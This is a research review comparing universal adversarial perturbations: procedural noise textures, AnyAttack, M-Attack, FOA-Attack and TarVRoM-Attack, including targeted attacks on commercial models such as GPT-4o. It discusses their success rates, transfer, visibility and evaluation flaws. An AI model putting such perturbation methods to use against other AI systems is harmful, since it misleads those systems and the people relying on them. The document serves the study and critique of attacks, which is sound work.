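Graphics programmers use procedural noise, a texture computed from a few parameters, to draw surfaces such as marble or cloud. Co, de Maupeou and colleagues noticed that some of these textures resemble universal perturbations and tested whether they have the same effect (*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, 2018).

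They used two kinds. Perlin noise starts with a grid laid over the image and a random direction at each grid point. For every pixel, the program looks at the four corners of the surrounding grid square. Each corner contributes the dot product of its direction with the offset from that corner to the pixel, and the program blends the four contributions with the curve s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³. The result p(x, y) rises and falls smoothly. Adding copies at doubled frequencies, known as octaves, supplies finer detail:

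S(x, y) = Σ p(2ⁿ⁻¹x/λ₁, 2ⁿ⁻¹y/λ₂), for n from 1 to Ω

Here λ₁ and λ₂ set the horizontal and vertical scale, and Ω is the number of octaves. A sine then turns the smooth slopes into bands:

G(x, y) = sin(2πφ · S(x, y))

As S increases, the sine goes through several full cycles, which produces light and dark bands like the contour lines on a map. A larger φ makes the bands thinner.

Gabor noise stamps copies of one small motif at random points. The motif is a striped patch that fades away from its centre:

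g(x, y) = exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos[(2π/λ)(x cos ω + y sin ω)]

λ is the distance between stripes, ω is their direction, and σ controls how quickly the patch fades. Co and colleagues gave every copy of the patch the same settings, so the texture is uniform across the image. Another setting adds copies rotated to other directions.

The experiment used 1,000 patterns of each kind, generated with random settings and added to 5,000 ImageNet photographs under a bound of 16/255. The controls were 10,000 arrays of random ±16 values. The targets were VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2, and a version of Inception-ResNet v2 trained on perturbed images to make it more robust.

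The measure was universal evasion, the share of images that a classifier labels wrongly with the pattern added. This includes images it would have labelled wrongly without the pattern, which made up 22.3% of images for Inception v3. The table gives universal evasion on Inception v3 in per cent.

| Pattern | Random ±16 | Gabor | Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 26.0 | 24.7 | 26.4 |
| Median | 27.0 | 49.1 | 57.7 |
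| Strongest | 27.9 | 61.8 | 73.2 |

The median random array raised the error rate by about 5 points, and the median Perlin pattern by 35. A larger L2 norm can't explain the difference, because random ±16 arrays already have the largest L2 norm the bound allows. However, the weakest textures did no better than random noise, so the effect depends on the settings.

Strong patterns also tended to work on several networks. The same Perlin pattern had a universal evasion rate of 86.7% on VGG-19, 77.4% on ResNet-50, 73.2% on Inception v3, 58.2% on Inception-ResNet v2 and 45.9% on the hardened version of Inception-ResNet v2.

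The experiment shows that a repeating texture can be enough to fool a network, but not how much of the effect comes from the repetition and how much from the smoothness. The random ±16 control cannot separate the two because it has neither a recurring motif nor any relation between neighbouring pixels. Blurred noise, which is smooth but has no regular bands, would help to separate them.

### Frequency, labels and the choice of pattern

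Co and colleagues found that the most important setting for Gabor noise was the distance between stripes. Its correlation with universal evasion was at least 0.52 on every network and 0.90 on the hardened one, with wider stripes working better. For Perlin noise, thinner bands worked better on the four ordinary networks, and wider bands worked better on the hardened one. Co and colleagues suggest that the hardened network had trained mostly on fine-grained perturbations and was therefore less prepared for coarse ones.

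The opposite trends for Gabor and Perlin noise need not conflict, because a linear correlation can't show a peak in the middle of a range. If networks are most sensitive to intermediate frequencies, and most of the Gabor patterns were finer than that and most of the Perlin patterns coarser, the two correlations would have opposite signs. This explanation would fit the sensitivity to low and middle frequencies that Tsuzuku and Sato found, but it still needs to be tested with both textures at matched frequencies.

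Co and colleagues point out that coarse, low-frequency patterns tend to be more visible than fine, high-frequency ones of the same norm. The wide stripes that worked best on the hardened network are therefore probably the easiest for a person to notice.

A pattern can fool a classifier without resembling an object the classifier was trained to recognize, though a resemblance may help. Resemblance alone should produce mostly the same wrong label, and usually the labels varied. For about 90% of the Gabor patterns, the most common wrong label applied to at most 9% of images, and for about 80% of the Perlin patterns, it applied to at most 10%. The strongest Gabor pattern on Inception v3 was one exception, with 37.8% of the fooled images labeled "window screen". Another Gabor pattern was nearly as strong, with universal evasion of 58.9%, but its most common label, "quilt", accounted for only 6.0%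 of the fooled images.

The researchers also counted the images for which at least one pattern in the collection fooled the classifier. For Perlin noise on Inception v3 this was 93.6%, about 20 points more than the best single pattern achieved. This gap overstates how much is lost by using one pattern for every image, because some of it comes from having many attempts and not from particular textures suiting particular photographs. Random noise gained almost as much, rising from 27.9% for the best single array to 46.8% for the best of 10,000 tries per image.

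Many photographs were vulnerable to nearly every pattern, and many others to hardly any. On each network, largely the same photographs were vulnerable to both textures (correlations of 0.89 to 0.92).

### Simplex and Worley noise

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, tried two more textures, simplex noise and Worley noise. Simplex noise is a variant of Perlin noise that uses a triangular grid instead of a square one, which removes visible directional streaks. The program can also compute it in three or four dimensions. Worley noise scatters points at random and shades each pixel by its distance from the nearest point, which fills the image with irregular cells.

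The bound was 0.0465 on the 0–1 scale, just under 12/255. The table shows the percentage of 50,000 ImageNet photographs that each network mislabelled. NAS is a network whose structure came from an automated search.

| Network | Simplex, four dimensions | Worley, 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 50.7 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| NAS | 36.2 | 41.8 |

Worley cells vary in size and shape, so a pattern doesn't have to repeat exactly to be effective. The ranking of noise types also depends on the images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, Simplex noise did slightly better than Worley noise on ResNet-50, at 39.0% against 37.0%.

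Yan and colleagues conclude that their textures outperform optimised universal perturbations. On VGG-19 at a bound of 0.04 (about 10/255), Worley noise reached 56.0%, compared with 54.3% for the best optimised perturbation in the test and 39.9% for one from the 2016 algorithm. But the 2016 perturbation came from a different network, and most of the other optimised perturbations came from methods that use no photographs.

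Perturbations computed on VGG-19 itself with ImageNet photographs do much better. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) lists fooling rates at 10/255 of 77.8% for the 2016 algorithm and 95.0% for the paper's own. A fooling rate counts changed answers rather than wrong ones, but the gap is too wide to be explained by this difference in measurement.

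A generic texture can therefore cause much of the damage, and fitting the pattern to the network adds a good deal more. This doesn't establish that optimised perturbations work for the same reason as procedural noise. Co and colleagues support the idea by noting that their textures look most like the perturbations Khrulkov and Oseledets computed for early layers, and that networks trained on photographs learn early filters that look like Gabor motifs. A more direct test would keep the strength of every frequency in an optimised perturbation but shift the waves at random, which would preserve its autocorrelation and destroy any recognisable motif. If the perturbation kept most of its effect, texture would be the main cause.

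### Feeding in the perturbation without the image

Zhang and colleagues asked which of the two, the image or the perturbation, has more influence on a network's answer. An ImageNet classifier computes 1,000 scores, called logits, one for each class. Usually only the highest matters, but they treated the full list as a description of what the network detects. They fed in the image a, the perturbation b and the sum c = a + b separately, and compared the three lists of logits with the Pearson correlation:

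r(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

Suppose a network has four classes. The image alone gives logits of (8, 2, 1, 1), the perturbation alone gives (1, 2, 1, 8), and the perturbed image gives (2, 2, 1, 9). The logits of the perturbed image correlate at 0.99 with those of the perturbation and at −0.32 with those of the image, so the perturbation dominates the output.

To check the measure, the researchers added together 1,000 random pairs of photographs. The network gave 445 of the sums the same label as one of their two photographs, and in 96% of these, that photograph had the higher correlation. For the other 555 sums, the label matched neither photograph, and the two correlations were closer together.

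The main analysis uses VGG-19 and one photograph, with "sea lion" as the target class for the targeted attacks. Gaussian noise serves as the reference. When its standard deviation is 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, the logits for the noisy photograph have a correlation of 0.91 with those for the clean photograph and little correlation with those for the noise alone.

A targeted universal perturbation reversed these roles. The logits of the photograph plus the perturbation correlated strongly with those of the perturbation alone, and almost not at all with those of the photograph alone. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the photograph, but less strongly.

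Image-specific perturbations gave the opposite result. The network mislabelled the perturbed image, but its logits still resembled those of the clean image more than those of the perturbation alone. It responded to the perturbation alone much as it would to noise. Zhang and colleagues explain that an image-specific perturbation forms meaningful features only in combination with its image, whereas a universal perturbation must contain such features itself. They therefore conclude that images behave like noise relative to a universal perturbation.

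### Universal perturbations from unrelated photographs

If images are only a noisy background, it should hardly matter which ones the attacker uses to compute the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues tested this by computing targeted perturbations from four image collections, with a bound of 10/255. They always attacked classifiers trained on ImageNet and tested the perturbations on ImageNet photographs. The table shows results for GoogLeNet, averaged over eight target classes.

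| Photographs used | Images given the target label (%) | Images given any changed label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9 | 77.7 |
| COCO, everyday scenes | 59.8 | 76.8 |
| Pascal VOC, common objects | 58.9 | 76.7 |
| Places365, places and scenery | 60.0 | 76.4 |

The differences between collections are far smaller than those between target classes, where the standard deviation was 5 to 8 points. An attacker evidently doesn't need photographs of the classes the network was trained on.

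The choice of background still matters, though, because plain white images and Gaussian noise both gave worse results than photographs. This is probably because the perturbation has to work despite the edges and textures of real scenes, which white images and random noise lack. So although "images behave like noise" is a fair description of the logits in the main analysis, it doesn't describe what photographs contribute when the attacker computes the perturbation.

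One photograph also cannot show how the correlations vary between simple and cluttered scenes. A perturbation without an image is an unusual input, so the logits it produces alone may not reflect its effect when added to a photograph.

The features that dominate also depend on the network. The sea-lion perturbation from VGG-19 made that network answer "sea lion" on 75.6% of images, and the closely related VGG-16 on 44.5%. On AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, it changed the answer on 35% to 54% of images but produced "sea lion" on 0.02% or fewer. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that a person who looks closely can see sea-lion-like shapes in the pattern.

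### Patches that resemble the target

Park and colleagues examined such shapes more systematically. They used the same algorithm, projected gradient descent, to compute universal and image-specific perturbations for a ResNet-18 that sorts pictures into ten broad classes, such as bird, truck and fungus. Most of the experiments used an L2 bound of 6.0, which allows an average change of about 4 brightness steps per value on a 224 × 224 image. Some used an L∞ bound of 8/255.

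To find out which parts of a universal perturbation make it effective, researchers cut out 64 random patches and tested each one alone. Each patch was 80 pixels square, about 13% of a 224 × 224 image. With the L2 bound, some patches were much stronger than others, so the researchers scaled them to the same norm. The most successful patches were also the ones in which a person could most easily recognise the target, such as a bird's head. For these perturbations, the visible motif seems to be part of what influences the network.

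The evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about the network. The researchers themselves judged the patches, using magnified versions, and they knew the target. In a blind test, people could try to name the target from each patch, but this would still not show whether anyone notices a bird's head when the perturbation lies over a photograph at its true strength.

### What a new network can learn from the perturbations

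Park and colleagues also measured how much useful information the perturbations contain about the real classes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a training photograph and pick a target class at random.
2. Add a perturbation aimed at that class.
3. Replace the photograph's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network on the relabelled pictures and test it on clean photographs with correct labels.

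In the training set, a photograph of a truck may be labeled "bird". The photographs have no systematic relation to their new labels, so the network can learn about real birds only from the perturbations.

Networks trained with image-specific perturbations reached up to 74.5% accuracy on clean photographs, while those trained with universal perturbations reached at most 23.2%, where guessing would give 10%. This was despite the universal perturbations looking more like their targets to the researchers. One reason may be that universal perturbations repeat the same patterns, so a network can do well on the training set by memorising them without learning anything that applies to real photographs.

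To see where the change happens, the team varied the number of images that share a perturbation.

| Images sharing each perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean photographs (%) | 74.5 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 34.3 | 21.8 | 19.1 |

Accuracy fell sharply between 8 and 32 images, but the target became clearly visible only from about 64. This is some of the best evidence that sharing a perturbation produces the recognisable motif, because only the number of images changed while the network, the algorithm and the bound stayed the same. It also shows that the motif appears gradually, since a perturbation shared by eight images works on several images without yet having a clear template-like pattern.

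The variety of the images mattered much less. Accuracy was 23.2% with mixed images, 23.9% with images from one broad class, such as dogs, and 27.1% with images from one narrow class, such as a single breed. Even similar pictures differ in pose, position and lighting, and those differences may be enough to remove most of the detail that suits one image. The comparison concerns what a network can learn, so it does not show whether perturbations for a single breed look less repetitive than those for mixed images.

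The universal perturbations also transferred less well than image-specific ones, which produced the target label more often for every class on both a second ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. This agrees with the sea-lion perturbation's failure outside the VGG family.

### Loss functions, photographs and the middle of the frame

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, changed the attacker's objective and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They computed untargeted universal perturbations with six loss functions, using 20,000 photographs from either ImageNet or COCO and a bound of 10/255. One loss increases activity in hidden layers, another maximizes the difference between the logits before and after the attack, and the others lower the score of the correct class or raise the score of a wrong class.

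Textures differed between losses, but each loss produced very similar textures from the two photograph collections, so the texture reflects the attacker's objective more than the photographs. For targeted perturbations, three different losses gave similar patterns, which makes sense because a fixed target leaves the attacker less freedom than the goal of causing any error.

Weng and colleagues compared the textures by eye and did not compute cosine similarity or autocorrelation. They measured how a separate network, DenseNet-121, responds to perturbations aimed at the class "goose". Its logits had correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 for perturbations computed on ResNet-50 with different losses. The correlations were much lower between perturbations from ResNet-50 and VGG-19. DenseNet-121's response therefore depends more on which network the attacker uses than on which of these targeted losses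 they choose.

The collections also gave mostly similar attack success. With the loss that separates the logits, the average fooling rate over three networks was 96.1% for ImageNet photographs and 95.6% for COCO. The exception was a loss based on the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, for which the rate fell from 88.3% with ImageNet to 77.5% with COCO.

The untargeted patterns also had an even texture in the middle and more object-like shapes near the border, which Weng and colleagues attribute to the subject of a photograph usually being in the middle. The perturbation that Huang and colleagues computed for ResNet50 fits this description, with coral-like shapes in the corners and a less distinct centre. A motif near the border may have less image content to compete with, while a texture in the middle has to interfere with the subject.

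### Photographs of textures

Photographs of fabric, gravel or bark can help test this explanation, because they usually have no central subject. In *A Study for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Texture Recognition*, Deng and Karam (2020) attacked four types of classifier on each of six collections of textures and materials. They used five universal attacks with an L∞ bound of 10/255.

The best fooling rate on each collection ranged from 81.5% on GTOS (ground surfaces) to 94.8% on MINC (household and building materials). Some attacks needed very few images. On one collection, 231 were enough for a fooling rate of 85.7%. Universal perturbations can therefore still fool a model on images that already contain repeating patterns.

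Most of the perturbations had dense, fine textures. Those for GTOS also had coloured spots and strips, which Deng and Karam found easier to see. They describe no contrast between the middle and the border, which is what one would expect if a central subject in the images causes such contrast, but they did not look for one. Measuring the autocorrelation separately in the middle and near the border of their perturbations would show whether there is one.

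The GTOS result is compatible with the 2023 finding that the choice of photographs hardly affects the pattern. Weng and colleagues changed only the attacker's photographs and always used classifiers trained on ImageNet, while Deng and Karam also changed what the classifiers were trained on. Together, the results suggest that the pattern depends more on the classifier's training than on the attacker's photographs. The GTOS classifiers also included a smaller ResNet than most of the others, but the classifiers for another collection, KTH, included the same ResNet, and Deng and Karam single out only GTOS for its visible spots.

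### Generators that adapt to the image

Weng and colleagues used the same loss functions with a generator that takes the source image as input. They call this attack universal because one trained network handles every image, although the perturbation changes from image to image.

The generator did respond to the content of the picture, producing different perturbations in flat and textured areas. In targeted attacks it tended to put fine patterns in plain parts of the background, where masking is weakest and a viewer would most easily notice them. The loss functions don't reward concealment, so an attack can adapt closely to an image and still look less natural than a fixed pattern.

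Adapting to the image helped in some tests of attack success and not in others:

| Test | Fixed pattern (%) | Generator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to four other networks, cross-entropy loss | 59.9 | 77.6 |
| VGG-19 to four other networks, cross-entropy loss | 52.8 | 60.8 |
| VGG-19 to four other networks, logit-similarity loss | 64.1 | 56.8 |
| Target label on the attacked network, margin loss | 78.1 | 70.0 |

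The first three rows cover untargeted attacks and give the share of answers that changed on networks the attacker did not use. The last row averages over three networks and eight targets. All figures are for attacks trained on ImageNet photographs. The fixed pattern's lead in the last row suggests that one strong, repeated signal can efficiently produce a chosen label.

### What each experiment isolates

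The experiments vary different things, so they answer different questions about template-like patterns.

| Experiment | What varies | What stays the same | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co and colleagues | Regular texture or random noise | Networks, images, L∞ bound | Smoothness changes along with regularity |
| Zhang and colleagues | Universal or image-specific perturbation | Network, photograph, target | The algorithm also changes |
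| Park and colleagues | Number of images sharing a perturbation | Network, algorithm, bound | The researchers judged the appearance |
| Weng and colleagues | Loss function or attacker's photographs | Networks, bound, training procedure | Comparison of textures by eye |
| Deng and Karam | What the classifier has learned | Attacks, L∞ bound | Size of the network and of the collection also vary |

In the logit analysis, Zhang and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the image-specific perturbation but a different optimiser for the targeted universal one, with a loss that raises only the sea-lion logit. This loss could itself favour a strong signal that does not depend on the image, so universality may not be the only reason for the contrast. Repeating the analysis on perturbations that differ only in how many images share them, as in the experiment by Park and colleagues, would remove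 this doubt.

### Evidence from vision-language encoders

A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the logit analysis or the patch test on vision-language encoders such as CLIP. The closest recent evidence is in *X-Transfer Attacks*, where untargeted perturbations contain building-like patterns mixed with marks that look like nonsensical text. These perturbations were optimised only to make the encoder's output for the perturbed image as different as possible from its output for the clean one. Earlier researchers had mostly found recognisable shapes in targeted perturbations.

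The encoders associated the patterns with unrelated things, such as cheese. In the ResNet-18 experiment, by contrast, the patches that looked most like the target were also the most effective at producing its label. People therefore can't reliably tell from a universal perturbation's appearance how a model will respond to it.

The shapes became clearer, and the attack more successful, as it drew on more encoders. At a bound of 12/255, the relative loss of accuracy on nine encoders that the attacker had not used, averaged over eight collections of images, rose from 48.4% with a single surrogate encoder to 69.2% with a pool of 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64. In the ResNet-18 result, the target likewise became visible as more images shared the perturbation. In both cases, the pattern became easier for people to recognise when it had to work under more conditions. The researchers again judged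 clarity themselves, and the relation is only a correlation.

The attacker's choice of photographs made little difference to success on these encoders, as with the older classifiers.

The logit analysis would need only a small change to work on CLIP. Instead of logits, the encoder produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image, so a researcher could compare the embeddings of the image, the perturbation and their sum. For the perturbations in *X-Transfer Attacks*, a low similarity between the image and the sum would be expected, because the attack directly minimises it. The similarity between the perturbation alone and the sum would be more informative. A high value across many different photographs would mean that the fixed pattern dominates the embedding regardless of the photograph, while a low value would mean that it works by interfering with each image differently.

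## Side-by-side comparisons of attacks at the same budget

Papers that introduce an attack usually show its perturbed images beside those of older attacks at the same norm bound. Many claims about how natural recent attacks look rest on these figures alone. One example is the remark about template-like patterns in the January 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues on universal targeted attacks against commercial image-and-text models.

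### Two versions of one paper

The method is called MCRMO-Attack in the paper's first version and TarVRoM-Attack in the later one. Both versions include a figure that compares several attacks at 16/255 on source images the attacker didn't use to compute the perturbations. In both, the researchers wrote that their own method best preserved the natural appearance of the images. In the first version, they also wrote that the patterns of AnyAttack, an older method, repeated across inputs, "suggesting limited adaptability". The later version omits this remark.

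The main text supports neither claim with a human study or a perceptual measure such as SSIM or LPIPS. The later version refers to an appendix for more pictures, similarity thresholds, commercial models, defences, budgets and targets, but mentions no ratings or perceptual scores there. The naturalness claim therefore relies on the researchers' own inspection of the images.

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, the paper that introduced M-Attack, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had already called AnyAttack's disturbance "template-like" and easy to notice. They did not define the term or measure any repetition.

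### How AnyAttack produces a perturbation

AnyAttack uses a generator, which Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, trained in four steps:

1. A CLIP image encoder, ViT-B/32, converts a target image x into an embedding E(x) of 512 numbers.
2. A decoder D converts the embedding into a perturbation δ = D(E(x)), within a bound of 16/255.
3. The program adds δ to an unrelated image xᵣ.
4. The encoder processes xᵣ + δ, and training adjusts the decoder so that the new embedding is close to E(x) and far from the embeddings of other images in the batch.

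The decoder never receives the source image xᵣ. Each training step also adds each δ to five different images, which favors perturbations that work regardless of the image. Training ran for 520,000 steps with 1,800 target images per step, or 936 million in all, drawn from a web collection of about 400 million. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the decoder on smaller collections, using two auxiliary models in addition to the CLIP encoder.

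Lu and colleagues list AnyAttack among the image-specific attacks. For a fixed target, however, it produces a universal perturbation, because δ does not depend on the source image. A small grid shows what this means for repetition:

| Source image | Target: cat | Target: bus | Target: pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | δ(cat) | δ(bus) | δ(pizza) |
| Street | δ(cat) | δ(bus) | δ(pizza) |
| Forest | δ(cat) | δ(bus) | δ(pizza) |

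Each column contains the same perturbation three times. Its repetition from the beach to the forest only confirms how AnyAttack works. The 2026 method also uses one perturbation per target, so repetition down a column can't distinguish the two attacks.

Repetition along a row, from one target to another, would be a real finding. It is unclear whether the remark in the first version of the paper describes this kind of repetition, because "inputs" could refer to either the source images or the target images that enter the generator.

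Both attacks could plausibly show some repetition across targets. AnyAttack's decoder applies the same weights to every target and has only 512 numbers from which to produce the 150,528 values of a perturbation, so its layers may leave a common texture. The 2026 method starts the perturbation for each target from a shared pattern, δ₀, which it learns in advance. In each round, the program adapts δ₀ to several targets, averages the results to get δ̄, and moves the shared pattern towards that average:

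δ₀ ← clip(δ₀ + η(δ̄ − δ₀)), with every value kept within ±ε

Here η sets how far the pattern moves. If the perturbations for four targets have values of +16, +16, +16 and −16 at some pixel, their average is +8. If two are +16 and two are −16, the average is zero. The shared pattern therefore keeps what the targets have in common. Later adaptation to a single target may preserve or overwrite this pattern.

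Neither paper's main text measures repetition across targets, though this would be simple to do. With 100 targets, a researcher could compute the cosine similarity of each of the 4,950 pairs of perturbations and compare their autocorrelations. Repeating this for the 2026 method with perturbations that start from zero would show how much overlap the shared pattern causes.

### Success on seen and unseen images

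In the 2026 paper, Lu and colleagues did test how well each perturbation carries over to new pictures. They took 100 target images from the COCO collection. For each target, they used 20 source images to compute the perturbation and 30 others to test it. A commercial model described the perturbed image and the target image, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counted as success.

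The comparison includes FOA-Attack, an image-specific method from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The UAP baseline modifies FOA-Attack to compute one perturbation for all source images. UnivIntruder is a universal attack with text targets. The table gives percentage success rates on GPT-4o.

| Attack | What the perturbation is fitted to | Seen images | Unseen images | Gap (points) |
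|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | Target only, by a trained generator | 6.2 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| M-Attack | Target and one source image | 91.2 | 3.4 | 87.8 |
| FOA-Attack | Target and one source image | 93.0 | 3.3 | 89.7 |
| UAP | Target and 20 source images | 66.7 | 38.0 | 28.7 |
| UnivIntruder | Target text, for any image | 15.0 | 17.9 | −2.9 |
| TarVRoM-Attack | Target and 20 source images | 85.5 | 61.7 | 23.8 |

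FOA-Attack produces perturbations that are closely adapted to their source image and almost always fail on any other. In an example from the paper's opening figure, FOA-Attack's perturbation for the target "cat" relies on shadows in the source photograph and fails on a picture without them.

AnyAttack has low success on both "seen" and unseen images, with practically no gap between them. The similar results are expected because its generator never processes the "seen" images. Its failure to adapt to the source image cannot fully explain its low success, because UAP and TarVRoM-Attack do not adapt their perturbations to new images either, yet they reach 38.0% and 61.7% on unseen images.

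AnyAttack did slightly better on unseen images than the two image-specific attacks (6.1% against 3.3% and 3.4%). The main text gives no success rate for clean images, so some of these successes may be due to two descriptions resembling each other by chance.

UnivIntruder's negative gap is another reason to be cautious about interpreting small differences. Its success rate was higher on unseen images, but the share of descriptions matching at least one of three target keywords fell from 22.9% on seen images to 14.1% on unseen ones.

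The success threshold is also lenient. TarVRoM-Attack's average similarity on unseen images was 0.27. Even if every failed attempt scored zero, the successful 61.7% averaged at most about 0.44 (0.27/0.617). In the scoring instructions that Li and colleagues published with this protocol, 0.3 to 0.5 means that two descriptions share a general theme but are not highly similar.

### Other explanations for AnyAttack's low score

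How the researchers ran AnyAttack for this comparison may partly explain this result. Two earlier papers tested it on GPT-4o at the same budget and 0.3 threshold, each with 1,000 images, and found it far more successful.

| Test | AnyAttack success (%) | AnyAttack average similarity | M-Attack success (%) | M-Attack average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 41.9 | Not given | 86.8 | Not given |
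| Jia and colleagues | 40.8 | 0.15 | 86.8 | 0.50 |
| Lu and colleagues, seen images | 6.2 | 0.04 | 91.2 | 0.53 |

AnyAttack's 6% success rate in the 2026 test is an uncertain estimate of what the method can do. In both earlier tests, its success rate fell to 8.2% when the threshold rose to 0.5, so about a third of its images had scores near the lower limit. A slightly stricter judge could therefore lower its success rate from 41% to about 6%. But AnyAttack's average similarity, which does not depend on a threshold, was also much lower in the 2026 test, while M-Attack's was about the same as before. Something specific to AnyAttack probably differed, such as the version of the trained generator or the way its images were prepared.

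AnyAttack still trails the image-specific attacks in the earlier tests, and its surrogate models are a likely reason. Jia and colleagues tested an older method, AttackVLM, with one surrogate at a time. At the 0.5 threshold, its success rate on GPT-4o was 5.3% with CLIP ViT-B/32, 16.2% with ViT-B/16 and 39.7% with a larger CLIP model trained on the LAION dataset. AnyAttack's generator depends mainly on ViT-B/32, the weakest of the three in that test, whereas M-Attack and FOA-Attack use all three.

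Li and colleagues found a similar effect. When they removed the large CLIP model from M-Attack's surrogates, success on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 66% on 100 images. But the best surrogate depends on the model under attack. On Claude 3.5, AttackVLM did better with ViT-B/32 (4.8%) than with the large model (0.3%).

AnyAttack's own results support the same conclusion. In a task where a model judges whether a text fits an image, Zhang and colleagues raised the attack's score from 17.5% to 44.8% by adding the two auxiliary models during fine-tuning. The generator had no access to the source image in either case, so the gain can't come from adapting better to that image.

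The amount of computation per target also differs greatly. AnyAttack's generator produces a perturbation for a new target in a single pass. The 2026 method, as its algorithm is printed, makes one update for every pair of source image and target view in each round. With 20 images, four views and 300 rounds, that is 24,000 updates per target. In Lu and colleagues' tests, increasing the number of rounds from 50 to 300 raised success on unseen images from 25.0% to 52.0% when the attack started from zero, and from 54.7% to 61.7% when it started from the shared pattern.

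None of these results isolates the cause of AnyAttack's weakness. Retraining its generator on the three CLIP models, or optimising its output further, could help narrow it down. If either change made AnyAttack nearly as successful as the 2026 method while δ stayed fixed for each target, failure to adapt to the source image could not be the main problem.

### The effect of more source images

Lu and colleagues also varied the number of source images used to compute each perturbation. The table gives percentage success rates on GPT-4o.

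| Source images | TarVRoM-Attack, seen | TarVRoM-Attack, unseen | UAP, seen | UAP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0 | 9.0 | 90.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 98.0 | 27.0 | 72.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 87.0 | 42.3 | 73.0 | 23.3 |
| 20 | 85.5 | 61.7 | 66.7 | 38.0 |

A perturbation computed from two images can rely on details of those two, and it fails on most others. The researchers suggest that a larger set reduces this reliance because a detail that helps on one image does nothing for the rest. The perturbation then fits the source images less closely but works much better on new ones. A fixed perturbation therefore succeeds more on varied images when it depends less on any particular one.

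The success rates on seen images are rough for small sets. With two source images, these rates are all multiples of 5% for both attacks and all three commercial models, which suggests 20 trials, or two images for each of ten targets. If so, 95.0% means 19 successes out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to nearly 100%. The rise on unseen images from 9.0% to 61.7% is much too large to attribute to chance.

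This experiment would be well suited to studying appearance, because the method and budget stay the same while the number of source images changes. In the earlier ResNet-18 experiment, a recognisable motif emerged gradually as more images shared a perturbation. The main text of the 2026 paper reports success rates for each set size but does not compare the patterns, so it does not show whether they also become more regular or easier to notice as the set grows.

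### Equal budgets, unequal amounts of change

Two attacks at 16/255 have the same upper limit on how much they can change each pixel, but one may change the image much more on average. Li and colleagues measured the average absolute change and the root-mean-square change for several attacks at this budget. The table converts their figures to brightness steps and adds the corresponding PSNR.

| Attack | Average change (steps) | Root-mean-square change (steps) | PSNR (dB) |
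|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 7.7 | 9.2 | 28.9 |
| AttackVLM, ViT-B/32 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 27.7 |
| AnyAttack | 12.2 | 13.3 | 25.7 |
| SSA-CWA | 15.0 | 15.3 | 24.4 |

AnyAttack's root-mean-square change is about 1.4 times M-Attack's, so some of the visible difference between the two could come from the strength of the perturbation rather than its texture.

Strength probably doesn't explain everything. In the forced-choice test described earlier, people picked out AnyAttack's images far more often than SSA-CWA's, even though SSA-CWA makes the larger changes in the measurements above. If the perturbations were similar in size in both studies, the arrangement of AnyAttack's changes must make them easier to see. A regular or coarse texture could have this effect, but the test did not measure which feature people noticed.

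The main text of the 2026 paper does not report the average or root-mean-square change for any method it compares, so its images may look more natural only because the changes are smaller.

Attacks with the same budget can also differ in how often they succeed. At 16/255, AnyAttack succeeded on 42% of the 100 images in the main GPT-4o test by Li and colleagues. M-Attack succeeded on 26% at 4/255 and 82% at 8/255, so it could probably match AnyAttack's success rate with less than half the budget. At equal success rates, their perturbations would differ even more in visibility than at equal budgets. However, M-Attack must compute a new perturbation for every source image, which took 90 minutes for 100 images in a test by Jia and colleagues.

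The attacked models' descriptions of the images are another kind of evidence about appearance. Li and colleagues counted how often a failed attack led to a vague description, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". For AnyAttack, this happened in 13% of failed attacks on GPT-4o and 76% on Gemini 2.0. For SSA-CWA, the figures were 21% and 75%. The descriptions sometimes reflect visible degradation even when the attack fails, but they vary too much between models to be a good substitute for human ratings.

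### What chosen figures can show

A single perturbed image can show that a texture is visible on a particular photograph, but figures rarely include the representative sample of images needed to judge which attack usually looks more natural.

Suppose a new attack looks more natural than its rival on only 20% of the 3,000 pairs of targets and unseen images in the 2026 protocol. Its designers could still fill a figure with examples chosen from those 600 pairs. If they drew five pairs at random instead, the chance that the new attack would look more natural in all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Random selection makes a small figure much more informative, but even if the new attack looked more natural in all five pairs, readers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it does so on at least 55% of all pairs.

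Comparing attacks on unseen images also puts image-specific attacks at a disadvantage. In this protocol, the researchers computed FOA-Attack's perturbation on one photograph and added it to another. A change that followed a shadow or a busy texture in the first photograph may land on open sky in the second. The figure can fairly illustrate the reuse of such a perturbation, but not how natural FOA-Attack looks when used as intended, with a new perturbation for each image.

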